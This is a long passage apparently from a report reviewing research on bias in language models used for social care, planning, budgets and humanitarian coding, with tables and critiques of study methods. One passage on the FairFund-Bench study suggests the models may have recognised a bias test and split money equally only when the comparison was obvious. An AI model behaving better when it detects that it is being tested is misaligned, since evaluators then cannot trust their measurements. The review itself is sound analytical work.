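The Think model's sample answers came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a broader set. That probably explains the difference in the first row, but Instruct also started from the Think model's first stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sample answers. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the original variety on average. On questions about contested values, where a planner might most want a range of views, the Think model lost 78% of the original variety.

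Some of this loss is welcome. On tasks with checkable answers, some of the answers that disappeared were mistakes, and in creative writing the post-trained models beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons. Advice about need can't be checked in the same way, so it is much harder to tell whether training has removed a mistake or a point of view.

Karouzos and colleagues also stopped the Think models from writing out their reasoning, and the variety did not come back. They concluded that changing how a model is used could not solve the problem alone. Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful because they recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety in creative writing by asking for several answers with a probability for each. The two results are compatible because Karouzos and colleagues kept asking for a single answer.

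### Does a leaning come from pretraining or post-training?

Post-training may not remove what a model picked up from the web. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested this for cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists study in people. The study swapped the sample answers used to fine-tune two models with different pretraining, and repeated the fine-tuning with different random seeds to separate real effects from chance. The pattern of biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the sample answers.

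Yahia and colleagues similarly concluded that post-training changed how strongly models preferred stereotypes but left the underlying mechanism largely in place. In three model families, post-training slightly reduced the preference for racial stereotypes. For stereotypes about professions, the preference rose by 14.1% in one family and 9.7% in another, and fell by 8.9% in the third. To test the mechanism, the researchers disrupted the words that named the group, then copied internal activity from each base model into its post-trained version, and vice versa. The copied activity restored the stereotyped preference about as well as the model's own activity did. The models had one to one and a half billion adjustable numbers, which makes them far smaller than those that councils buy.

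Opinions seem to be easier to change. Liu and colleagues took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They built 11 sets of training examples, varying the share that gave one group's answer from 0% to 100%, and used them to post-train three models with five sequences of methods. Only this share changed within each sequence, so differences in the models' answers can be attributed to it.

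On questions that the training examples covered, the models usually exaggerated the mixture. Averaged over the uneven mixtures, their answers were further from an even split than the examples were in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, topic and method, by up to 18 percentage points. Part of the exaggeration comes from counting only the most likely answer, which is how 60:40 became 100:0 in the example about loneliness. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, the exaggeration shrank but did not disappear. On questions that the examples did not cover, the models' answers moved in the same direction, but usually by less than the mixture.

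Models that learned to write out their reasoning before answering largely stopped exaggerating the mixture in their training examples, which is encouraging because many current models work this way. They still reproduced it, so if 70% of the examples favoured one group, roughly 70% of the answers did too. A balanced second round of fine-tuning on sample answers could undo a preference, but a balanced round of DPO left most of it intact. The preferences also passed to smaller models trained only on the first model's answers to ordinary tasks, such as maths problems.

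These experiments tested different things, so they disagree less than they seem to. Yahia and colleagues measured associations between words after general-purpose post-training, while Liu and colleagues trained models directly on opinions and then prompted them for opinions. Liu and colleagues also found that scores on social-bias tests did not consistently change when the opinions did. A supplier's good result on a stereotype test is therefore weak evidence of which policy framing its model will tend to use.

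Post-training can also make answers both more accurate and more one-sided. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compared base and post-trained models of the same size on estimates of human perspectives. The post-trained models' errors varied much less than the base models' but leaned more consistently in one direction, and their average was further from zero. A single estimate from a post-trained model was still more accurate, because the reduction in scatter outweighed the lean. Averaging many answers removes only the scatter, so if every officer in a council uses the same model, the lean remains across all their cases. The researchers call this comparison soft evidence because they did not vary the post-training recipe itself.

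### Overt and covert bias

Post-training seems to reduce overt bias, which is a difference in a model's answers when the text names a person's group, for example by stating that the person is Black. Covert bias is a difference that appears when the text only hints at the group, for instance through dialect. Researchers can measure covert bias with a counterfactual swap that changes only the dialect.

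*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models described African Americans fairly positively when the request mentioned race, but judged speakers of African American English negatively when dialect was the only clue to race. The gap was widest in newer models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. This suggests that the feedback trained models to avoid negative statements about a named group without removing the older associations. But those models also differed from their predecessors in size and training text, so human feedback may not be what widened the gap.

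*Dialect vs Demographics* does, however, cite evidence that filters disproportionately remove African American English from training corpora, and that reward models are about four percentage points less accurate on it and often give it lower scores. Both the selection of training text and the rating of answers could therefore plausibly put the dialect at a disadvantage.

Naming the group does not always reduce bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that a model was more biased when it was told which dialect a tweet was in than when it saw only the wording. The label named the dialect but not the writer's race, so it may not have triggered the caution that models learn about race. The case file of a woman like Mrs Ellis may state neither her dialect nor her race. But if her council's software transcribes a visit word for word, the model receives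 her dialect along with her account of the bath.

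## What do models assume when asked to judge places or divide budgets?

When a language model suggests a lunch club to an isolated woman of 84, its default answer affects one person. Planners can also ask a model which streets look unsafe, how to divide a budget or whom to help first, often without saying which values should guide the answer. In 2026 several research teams put such questions to models and compared the answers with a reference, such as human descriptions or actual government spending. Their findings depend partly on the reference they chose.

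### Whose view of a street?

In *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 3,000 street photographs from around the world to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a neutral request, they asked for a brief impression of the scene. In seven other requests, they used the same words but asked for the impression of "a person with a cultural background from" a named region, such as Sub-Saharan Africa.

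The researchers then used software that turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured the distance between two descriptions of the same photograph as

d = 1 − cos(e₀, e₁)

where e₀ is the vector for the neutral description and e₁ the vector for the regional one. If the two vectors point in the same direction, the cosine is 1 and the distance is zero.

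Descriptions from the viewpoint of Europe and Northern America were an average distance of 0.134 from the neutral ones, about 23% closer than the average of 0.174 for the other six regions. This viewpoint was the closest in all three models. When the researchers divided the world into 20 regions instead of seven, Northern America and Western Europe were the closest.

Nobody from any of these regions took part in the comparison, so it can't show that the neutral description matches how Europeans or Americans see a street. When asked to write as someone from a region, a model relies on its own picture of that region, which may be a stereotype. The neutral description may already take a Western viewpoint, or the models may add more local colour when they write as someone from Africa than as someone from Europe. Either way, leaving the region out of the request does not produce a description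 equally close to every viewpoint.

Zhao and colleagues also had the models score each street from 0 to 100 on six qualities. Asking for a European or North American viewpoint moved the scores least, by 0.19 to 0.29 standard deviations depending on the model, while asking for a Sub-Saharan African one moved them most, by 0.35 to 0.51. Scores for wealth and safety changed most with the viewpoint, and those for beauty were fairly stable. This is awkward for planners, who are more likely to want a map of safety than of beauty.

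The researchers compared the models with real people using 1,000 photographs from Geograph, an archive in which volunteers describe places in Britain and Ireland. Asking for a British viewpoint brought the models closer to the volunteers' descriptions, but only by 0.005 to 0.016, which left a distance of about 0.52. The volunteers' descriptions also varied much more, with an average distance of 0.73 from the centre of the group, compared with about 0.4 for each model. The models' descriptions were far more positive, with average sentiment scores of 0.82 to 0.98 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the volunteers.

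Part of this gap may come from the task. The standard instructions asked the models for one paragraph of 55 to 75 words about visible features, while volunteers could write about anything that interested them. But the models also missed differences between groups of people when scoring streets. For pairs of streets that people of different genders, ages or countries had judged differently, the model's scores favoured the same street for every group in 81.7% of cases. They reproduced the human pattern in only 2.2%, although this strict test required a match for every group.

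The scores still agreed moderately well with those from an older system trained on human ratings, with rank correlations of about 0.6 for beauty and 0.3 for boredom. A council could get a plausible map of how safe its streets look on average, but the map might not show that older and younger residents disagree about how safe a particular underpass looks.

### What counts as an ordinary city?

Two of the same researchers led a second study, *Mapping the City Through the Lens of Language Models* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which gave ten small open models facts about real but unnamed urban centres. For each of 40 indicators, the models rated how typical a centre was of what people mean by a city, on a scale from 1 to 7.

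The urban centres that the models rated as most typical had about 500,000 residents and 21 square kilometres of built surface, compared with global midpoints of 110,000 residents and 4.5 square kilometres. Philadelphia and San Antonio came out as the most typical real cities. Whether this is a bias depends on the reference used, because most urban centres are small but many of their residents live in the large ones.

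Typicality rankings also varied by region. European cities ranked 10.8 percentage points above the global midpoint, Northern American cities 10.0 points above, and Sub-Saharan African cities 10.2 points below. To investigate why, the researchers used the indicators that do not measure a city's size and adjusted for other differences between cities.

| Adjustment | Europe | Northern America |
|---|---|---|
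| None | +14.1 | +10.3 |
| Population, built surface and density | +10.2 | +1.5 |
| The same, plus human development | +4.2 | −2.3 |

Most of the tilt therefore reflects a preference for large, developed cities, which are common in the West. The practical result may be much the same for a planner in a small, poor town, because advice written for an "ordinary city" could assume roads and services that the town does not have.

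The models also tended to rate places as more desirable when they rated them as more typical. The researchers could measure both ratings reliably in only 16 of 60 comparisons, and in all 16 the rank correlation between them was at least 0.90. All ten models were far smaller than today's leading ones.

### Places that never come up

A planner may also want to know what a neighbourhood already has. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, tested models on restaurants, which are not a social service but are easy to check. They asked five models for recommendations in 304 neighbourhoods of five American cities, on behalf of 320 invented users who differed in age, sex, income and where they lived.

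On average, 31% of the names matched no real restaurant nearby. This problem disappeared when the researchers supplied a list of 100 real restaurants and told the model to choose ten. But 41.5% of the listed restaurants were never chosen for any of the 320 users, and all five models left out 18.8% of them. If the models had left out restaurants independently of one another, the expected figure would have been 2.0%.

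A good adviser also recommends some places repeatedly, so leaving a restaurant out isn't necessarily a mistake. More worryingly, the number of online reviews mattered about 14 times as much as the average rating in predicting a recommendation. A verified directory would stop a model from inventing a lunch club for Mrs Ellis, but if the same pattern holds for social services, the model might still overlook a good one that nobody has written about.

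In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) asked four chatbots "What do developing countries need?" and three similar questions. They argue that the answers relied on Western ideas of development and left out explanations from the Global South. The questions resemble those that aid analysts ask about whole countries, but the evidence is thin because it consists of 16 answers that the two researchers interpreted themselves.

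### Dividing a national budget

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany. Each model answered six times per country, which made 48 budgets in all. The researchers told each model that it was a public policy expert, described the country's main problems and asked it to assign a percentage to each of 72 budget lines in twelve areas.

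The researchers compared the results with approximate shares of actual spending, based on figures from the OECD and the EU's statistics office. The table's last column, calculated here for comparison, shows what each area would get if all 72 lines received the same amount.

| Area | Reference | Average of the four models | Equal amount per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 40–45% | 15.3% (Spain), 14.1% (Germany) | 6.9% |
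| Health | 25–30% | about 18.6% | 15.3% |
| Family | 8–10% | about 5.9% | 8.3% |
| Employment | 5–6% | about 11.2% | 9.7% |
| Housing | 1–3% | 8.7% (Spain), 8.2% (Germany) | 9.7% |

Pensions got about a third of their reference share, and housing got more than four times its own. The models also disagreed. For Spain, Claude gave 25.6% to pensions and GPT-4o gave 7.9%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek proposed almost the same budget for Spain and Germany, while Claude gave pensions about six percentage points less for Germany. The developer's country did not reliably predict the budget, since the American Claude and the Chinese DeepSeek produced the most similar ones.

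Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán think the models mirror public debate. Newspapers write a lot about housing shortages and youth unemployment, whereas pensions arrive every month without much comment. This would fit with training text over-representing whatever is new or disputed. They argue that a pattern shared by four models in two countries must come from the training data.

But the four models also shared a prompt that described some of the problems that received the extra money. The Spanish version mentioned the housing crisis and youth unemployment of about 28%, and the German version mentioned housing shortages in large cities. An expert who read those descriptions might also have moved money to housing. The prompts can't explain everything, though, because both versions also mentioned an ageing population, and pensions still fell far short.

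The number of budget lines in each category is another possible explanation. Housing had seven lines and pensions only five, although pensions cost about twenty times as much. Splitting the money evenly across the lines, which requires no judgement about social policy, would therefore underfund pensions and overfund housing. The models' averages for pensions, health and housing all lie between the reference and an even split, so the number of lines could account for much of the difference. It can't account for employment or family spending, where the averages fall outside that range.

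The list also included education, justice and the environment, for which the reference gave no share. Any money a model allocated to these areas therefore lowered its pension share relative to the reference. A rough correction is to compare only the five areas in the table. Within those five, pensions received about 26% of the models' money, compared with 49% in the reference. This correction raises the models' pension share from just over a third of the reference share to about half, but it also raises their housing share from about four times the reference share to about six times.

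Researchers could test whether training data caused the pattern by removing the named problems from the prompt, changing the number of lines per area or comparing models with different training text. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán ran none of these tests, although they list changes to the prompt as future work. For now, the training-data explanation is a reasonable guess.

There is also a problem with the statistics. The study used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the results from lowest to highest and checks whether some models' results cluster at one end. With N results in total, n for each model, and R as the sum of one model's ranks, the test statistic is

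H = 12/(N(N + 1)) · Σ R²/n − 3(N + 1)

The study reports H values of up to 49.5, which is more than is possible with 24 budgets per country, six from each of four models. Without ties, H is largest when the models don't overlap at all, so that one model has ranks 1 to 6, the next has 7 to 12, and so on. The rank sums are then 21, 57, 93 and 129, and H is 21.6. Ties can raise the maximum to 23. The follow-up test's results are also impossibly high. Its statistic can't exceed 36 when six runs are compared with six others, yet the study reports 555 and 628.

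The most likely explanation is that the researchers counted each budget line as a separate result. Five pension lines in six runs make 30 results per model, which would allow values as high as 900. But lines from the same budget are not independent, because more money for one leaves less for the others. The reported significance levels are therefore unreliable. Some differences are clear without a test. For example, Claude's six pension shares for Spain were all between about 24% and 26%, while GPT-4o's average was 7.9%.

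### Which budget should be the reference?

Even a perfect experiment would have to compare the models' budgets with something, and actual spending is not a neutral baseline. Pension budgets reflect promises that governments made decades ago to people who have since paid their contributions. A finance minister can't cut them by two thirds in one year, so the models' budgets are useless as a plan for next year. They are harder to dismiss when the question is what a country should spend if it could start again. Someone who thinks Spain has neglected housing could call the models' budget a correction.

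Using actual spending as the reference resembles Bradshaw's comparative need, since the standard is what people already receive. A panel of experts could instead draw up a budget, which would be closer to normative need, or researchers could ask residents how they would divide the money. Each reference could lead to a different verdict on the same model. For example, if residents wanted 10% for housing, the models' 8.7% would be slightly too low.

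The most useful reference is probably the one that fits the decision. Budget officials seldom divide a whole national budget from scratch. They more often decide how to use a small increase or where to cut, and a model's answer to that question could be quite different. The choice of reference matters because Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán also cite experiments in which people moved their own budgets towards a biased model's.

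### Who deserves help?

Planners also divide money and services among individuals. Social scientists use the word deservingness for the judgement that some people in need merit help more than others. Wim van Oorschot and Femke Roosma have drawn together surveys from several Western countries and found that the public judges welfare claimants by five criteria, known as CARIN:

- **Control:** whether people caused their own hardship.
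- **Attitude:** whether they seem grateful.
- **Reciprocity:** whether they have contributed to society or helped others.
- **Identity:** whether they belong to the same group as the person judging.
- **Need:** how severe their hardship is.

Only one of the five criteria is need. Suppose one version of Mrs Ellis's file says she fell on an icy step and another says she fell after drinking. She has the same difficulty getting into the bath in both, but under the control criterion she has less claim to help if she had been drinking.

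*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested whether language models make this distinction. Lukk wrote appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, based on those of a crowdfunding site, and combined them with names that suggest a person's race and gender. The appeals explained the hardship in five ways. In one of the rent stories, for example, the person lost a job after months of weak sales, quit in the hope of finding something better, or was fired for missing shifts because of drinking. Lukk gave the resulting 600 appeals to 14 models. In one task, a model divided $10,000 among several people.

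The amount people received depended on the cause of their hardship. People whose hardship had an outside cause received an average of $469 more than those who had caused it by an ordinary choice. That second group received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause such as alcoholism. But among people with a stigmatised cause, those who had started treatment received $795 more than those who had not. These differences are substantial, given that an equal split among five people would give each $2,000.

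The pattern held across models and tasks, and some of the largest models followed it most closely. Lukk warns that models that reproduce human judgements may also penalise people for stigmatised needs. The models do well when measured against public opinion, but when measured against need, they are biased against people who are blamed for their hardship. A test that only swaps names would not detect this bias.

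Names had much smaller effects, which depended on how Lukk asked the question. When the models rated one appeal at a time from 1 to 5, they gave Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants between 0.05 and 0.09 points more than White claimants. When they ranked several appeals together, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 of a position behind White claimants. Hispanic claimants also seemed to fall behind, but that result could be due to chance, and there was no clear difference for Black claimants. A study's design can therefore affect whether the same models appear to favour or disadvantage Asian claimants, and Lukk thinks such differences in design help explain why earlier studies of bias contradicted one another.

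The gaps also depended on how obvious the comparison was. In the transparent version, models saw identical stories under different names, and most divided the money equally. In the disguised version, the stories differed as well, and Lukk rotated the names among them to isolate the effect of a name. The average racial gap was $36 in the transparent version and $121 in the disguised one. For gender, it was $25 and $102.

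The models may have recognised a test of bias, or they may have learned from similar tests in their training text. Lukk also offers a kinder explanation, that the models split the money equally because that is the right answer when only the name differs. But that principle should also apply when the comparison is harder to see. Some of the increase may be noise. The study averages the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, so random variation raises the average, and answers can vary more once a model stops splitting the money equally.

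A name is a weak signal of race or gender, so other clues could have larger effects. All the appeals were in English and had the same author. Lukk did not show the appeals to people, so we don't know from this study whether the models penalise self-inflicted hardship more or less than a human would.

### When the file says little

Social class affected models' answers more than race did in a study of school counselling. Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, collected 243,000 answers from six models about fictional American students. Each description referred either to "a student" or to a student with a label, such as "low-income" or "Hispanic male". The models answered questions about the student's prospects and treatment on scales from 1 to 4.

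When the description contained almost nothing except the label, low-income students scored 0.59 points below the unlabelled student on plans for after graduation, and affluent students scored 0.39 points above. With so little information, a model may be predicting what usually happens to students from poor families. But a counsellor should recommend what a student could do, and past enrolment is a poor guide to that.

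More detail usually reduced the difference between labelled and unlabelled students. Its average size was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete facts such as grades and attendance. This is consistent with vague requests bringing out a model's default answer. A model may therefore rely more on assumptions about women of 84 when a summary describes Mrs Ellis as "frail and struggling" than when it records two falls and a bath she can't get into.

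This remedy did not work for every model. DeepSeek's reasoning model still rated labelled students 0.29 points higher on average when the description contained ordinary grades and attendance. Other results contradicted the usual expectations of prejudice. With minimal information, the models rated African American girls 0.37 points above the unlabelled student in college counselling. When a description was vague and negative, they rated nearly every labelled group higher than the unlabelled student, as if to compensate.

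Only 111 of the 756 combinations of group, level of detail and type of decision showed a statistically significant difference. GPT-5.2 had a significant overall difference for just one of the 14 groups. A planner can't assume that every model has the same bias, or that a bias in one kind of decision carries over to another.

### What people and models accept as fair

Few studies give people and models exactly the same cases. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) does, using a game in which four pirates have divided ten items of treasure. Each model took the role of one pirate and judged its own share, and the researchers compared its answers with those of 150 people.

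In one example, the pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and receives items worth $73. A share is proportional if it is worth at least a quarter of the total, or $59, so this one is proportional. It is envy-free if the pirate would not prefer anyone else's items. When items can't be divided, often no allocation meets these standards for everyone, so economists also use looser ones. One accepts a share that would become proportional with one more item.

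People accepted shares that met only a looser standard about half the time. Most models accepted them far less often, and those with the most advanced reasoning almost never did. Han and colleagues point out that a model that requires perfect fairness may reject a compromise everyone involved would accept. The models gave the same answer as the matching person only 55% to 67% of the time. Models and people agreed most about very small and very large shares, where people also agree with one another.

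The standard a model used depended partly on the form of the question. The researchers used another language model to classify the written reasoning of three models. When a pirate saw only its own share and had to say whether it was acceptable, the models mostly checked whether it came to a quarter. When asked whether to swap with another pirate, they mostly reasoned about their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free.

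This is compatible with Lukk's finding that models follow human ideas of deservingness, because Han and colleagues explicitly leave out need and merit. Their pirates have no needs and have done nothing to earn or forfeit a share. The study shows that a model can be stricter than people about equal treatment, but it can't show how a model would weigh Mrs Ellis's bath against someone else's rent.

### Are these preferences stable enough to measure?

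If the wording of a question can change the answer, models may have no settled assumptions to measure. This objection began with studies that gave models questionnaires about values. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested changes that should not matter, such as reversing the order of options that ran from "very important" to "not at all important". These changes often moved a model's apparent preference by more than one standard deviation of human answers. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, notes that theories of human values assume a person's values stay much the same across situations, and questions whether this holds for models.

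Some tests also push models towards answers that count as bias. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked ten older models questions such as whether to interview a candidate from India or one from the UK, and told them to answer in a single word. It counted any answer that named a country as bias, so even a model that chose each country half the time would get the worst possible score. The test therefore partly measures whether a model follows instructions.

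By contrast, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) changed the prompts and the order of the options, and found that scores for how well models matched human opinion remained highly correlated. Both findings can be true, because if a new format raises every score by the same amount, the old and new scores are still perfectly correlated. A comparison between countries could therefore still hold after a change of format, even if a statement about a model's exact position did not.

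*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) criticises earlier work for treating instability as a single phenomenon, and researchers are still developing better measures, such as the benchmark *GYROval* (2026). For now, it makes sense to judge each result by whether it held when the test changed. The effect of blame in Lukk's study held across three tasks and 14 models. The neutral street description stayed close to Western viewpoints across models and different ways of dividing the world. The portrait of a typical city hardly changed when the researchers gave the instructions in Chinese. But the direction of racial bias changed with the task, and nobody has yet repeated the budget experiment with a different list of budget lines.

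Instability should not reassure a planner. Two officers using the same model and the same files could end up favouring different groups if one asks it to rate applicants one at a time and the other asks it to rank them all together. The differences in Lukk's study were small, but a small difference can decide who gets the last place on a list.

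## What is lost when AI reports what people say they need?

An officer who has never met Mrs Ellis needs someone to report what she said about her bath before weighing it against someone else's rent. An aid agency that interviews thousands of refugees may have nobody with time to read every answer. Language models can summarise what people say or sort it into categories. Some urban planning researchers also use them to produce answers on behalf of residents nobody has asked.

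### The same care record for a man and a woman

At the London council that Rickman studied, social workers assessing older people wrote a short "pen portrait" of each person's needs. Rickman took portraits of 200 to 500 words and had Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, write a second version of each with the person's gender changed. Rickman left out portraits that would not describe a comparable situation after the change, such as those that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy. The final set had 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men. Their average age was 82.5.

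Four models then summarised both versions of every portrait at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Two of the models, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, came out in 2024, while the other two, BART and T5, date from 2019 and served as benchmarks. Both versions of a portrait contain the same health terms, so a model without gender bias should use them about equally often for men and women.

| Model and type of term | Women's summaries | Men's summaries | Difference for men |
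|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | +4.7% |
| Gemma, mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | +8.1% |
| Gemma, physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | +9.9% |
| Llama 3, physical health | 13,696 | 13,618 | −0.6% |
| Llama 3, mental health | 2,930 | 2,912 | −0.6% |
| Llama 3, physical appearance | 1,854 | 1,844 | −0.5% |

All three of Gemma's differences were statistically significant. None of Llama 3's were, and Llama 3 did not use any single word significantly more often for one gender. The two older models showed a few differences.

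Gemma also used different words for men and women. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. "Despite" was more common for women, usually in sentences about how well they managed despite their difficulties. Gemma was more likely to begin a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes...") and a man's by describing the man.

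One portrait described an 84-year-old who lived alone, as Mrs Ellis does. Gemma wrote that the man "has a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". It wrote of the woman: "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." An officer deciding whom to visit first would probably pick the man.

In another pair, the carers sometimes arrived late. According to Gemma's summary for the man, he liked his routine and enjoyed going out, so disruptions could be a problem for him. According to the woman's summary, the agency knew about the late visits and usually resolved the problem promptly. Her summary included nothing about what the late visits meant for her.

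Gemma's summaries of men were more negative in tone, which may well get men more help, because councils allocate care according to need. Someone who looked only at tone might instead conclude that the model was biased against men. Comparing the two versions shows that they differ but not which is better, so Rickman also searched the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, where a summary mentioned a condition missing from the original record. The extra health details about men were almost all genuine, so the women's summaries had left out more of what was in the record.

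Every sentence in the woman's summary could be true, and a colleague checking the draft for false statements would find nothing to correct.

The significance tests for the totals in the table probably overstate how certain the differences are, because they count every word as separate evidence even though each record produced six summaries per gender. The findings for individual words are more reliable because they also had to pass a test that compared versions of the same record. Rickman got similar results with about 400 artificial case notes.

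Gemma and Llama 3 were also small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and they summarised short texts rather than an eleven-year file. Nobody measured whether the summaries changed a care decision. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), which announced the journal version, reported that over half of England's local authorities used language models to support social workers. But Newcastle's note-taking tool, for example, uses an OpenAI model, which Rickman did not test. Since Gemma and Llama 3 behaved so differently despite their similar size and age, a council can't tell from either result whether its own tool has the problem.

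### What social workers find in the drafts

In its *Transcribing trust* project, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, examined how social workers use note-taking tools like Newcastle's. The project's report, *Scribe and prejudice?*, published in February 2026, is based on 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, across 17 local authorities. The interviews took place in England and Scotland from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026).

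The social workers were mostly enthusiastic. In the CELCIS webinar transcript *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, said that some had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Some were working close to nine to five for the first time in years. *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, in Professional Social Work Magazine, reports that one social worker told the Institute the tool let them see four times as many people a month.

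Some of these benefits could help people to be heard. Social workers who no longer had to type during a visit felt more present in the conversation. One used the time she saved to ask children about their day at school, which went beyond the contact the law required. Others thought the recordings captured details they would have forgotten. If the summary of Mrs Ellis's visit leaves something out, a tired social worker typing notes might have missed it too.

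Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the same webinar that staff in a pilot had saved up to nine hours a week. Morgan also expected adults who later ask to see their childhood files to find a fuller account of their lives. The council trained 1,100 staff but did not require them to use the tool, and about 300 use it regularly.

The interviews also turned up serious errors. One draft mentioned suicidal thoughts that the person had never expressed. The social worker caught the mistake, but noted that it could have had consequences if it had gone into the case notes. Other drafts contained the wrong names. In one example, the draft covered subjects like the weather or someone's pets, when the social worker needed a record of how much the parents' arguments were distressing a child.

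Several social workers also criticised the drafts' tone as "very academic and very formal", and one called the way a tool referred to children "horrific". Suppose Mrs Ellis says, "I have a wash at the sink, because the bath frightens me," and the draft reads "Manages personal care independently at the sink". Nothing in the draft is false, but it omits her fear of the bath, which might have led the officer to offer a handrail or a bath seat.

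Researchers in health care have made a similar argument about ambient scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* describes an article arguing that these tools select and reformulate what happens in a consultation, which affects how staff later understand the patient. In the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences* (2026), researchers warn that losing patients' stories could further disadvantage already marginalised people. These arguments are reasons to look for a loss, but they don't measure one.

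Social workers are responsible for checking the drafts, but they don't agree on what that involves. Some spent two minutes looking for glaring errors, while others checked line by line and saved no time. Nobody told the researchers that errors had got into their own records, but several people had seen what they took to be AI errors in colleagues' work. The colleague who visited Mrs Ellis would probably notice an invented remark about suicide, but the officer who wasn't there has no way to notice that the draft leaves out her fear of the bath.

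Interviews can't show how often such errors happen, and few councils have tried to find out. Their evaluations tend to measure time saved. One manager wanted to know whether social workers could go from one home visit a day to two. If councils fill the saved time with extra visits, social workers will have less time to check the drafts. For that reason, Parker, an associate director at the Institute, wants some of the saved time set aside for checking.

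The errors could matter beyond the council. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reported a warning that the tools were affecting the integrity of documents and posed significant risks for family justice. Social workers had little guidance when the Institute did its interviews. Government departments in England have since published some, as *AI in social care* (TRFT Library and Knowledge Service, 2026) noted in November.

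Being recorded can also change what people are willing to say. Some children associated recording devices with police interviews, and social workers said they would not use the tools with people who had paranoia. Bruff added that transcription can be less accurate for people with some accents or speech impediments. In these cases, part of the person's account may be lost before a model summarises it.

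Carers seem more willing to accept AI summaries of needs assessments when they are told that a social worker checks them. Meers and colleagues gave carers in England one of three descriptions of an assessment. In one, the social worker took notes by hand or keyboard. In the other two, an AI tool wrote the summary, but only one mentioned a check by a social worker. When the check was not mentioned, ratings fell on almost every question. When it was, carers rated the AI version higher than ordinary notes on transparency and on whether the person could provide enough information for a fair decision, but lower on privacy and on whether the council treated the person as a person rather than a case.

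### Sorting answers into categories

Aid agencies often need to count how many people lack food or medicine, so someone has to read each interview and assign it to a category, which researchers call coding. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do this for KoboToolbox, a data collection platform for humanitarian work.

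The study used 150 invented English transcripts in which refugees in a camp described needs that aid had not yet met. The main need in each had to go into one of nine categories, which included food, medical treatment, physical safety and income. One category, inclusivity, covered discrimination and exclusion. "Other" was for needs that fitted no listed category, and irrelevant answers had a separate category.

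Two people with experience of humanitarian interviews coded every transcript, and a lead researcher settled their disagreements. The team then tested 46 set-ups of 20 language models, such as the same model with and without written reasoning. Each set-up coded every transcript seven times, and the team used its most common answer.

To compare the models with the experts, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

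α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement the researchers observed, and Dₑ is the disagreement they would expect if the codes were assigned at random. If a model disagrees with the experts on 10% of transcripts and random codes would disagree on 85%, alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.85, or about 0.88. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and researchers usually treat 0.80 or above as reliable.

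Of the 46 set-ups, 32 reached 0.80. The best, a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.922, close to the 0.938 agreement between the two human coders. It matched the experts' final choice 92.6% of the time, and when it differed, it usually chose another need that the person had described as important. Written reasoning helped a great deal, raising Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.651 to 0.838. The researchers estimated that the models cut coding time by 94%, so an agency could analyse interviews that would otherwise go unread.

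Some weaknesses did not show in the overall scores. Marston and colleagues rated the best set-up of each of the 14 models that had reached 0.80 on the kinds of transcript they expected to be hard.

| What the transcript contained | Transcripts | Strong models | Moderate models | Weak models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A need outside the listed categories | 40 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Discrimination as the main need | 19 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
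| A main need that was implied or buried among others | 36 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

In the first two rows, a model counted as strong if it was right more than 91% of the time and weak if it was right less than 80% of the time. For the third row, the thresholds were 75% and 65%.

No model was good at recognising needs outside the listed categories. Needs in the transcripts such as clothing, heating and electricity belonged under "Other", but the models tended to choose the nearest listed category. The list is normative because the agency decides in advance what people can be recorded as needing. Refugees can show the agency that its list is incomplete only through "Other", so a model that underuses that category makes the list look more complete than it is.

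The weaker models often recorded discrimination as a missing service. For example, if a clinic turns a woman away because of her ethnicity and the model codes her need as medical treatment, the agency may send more medicine to the clinic, which still won't admit her.

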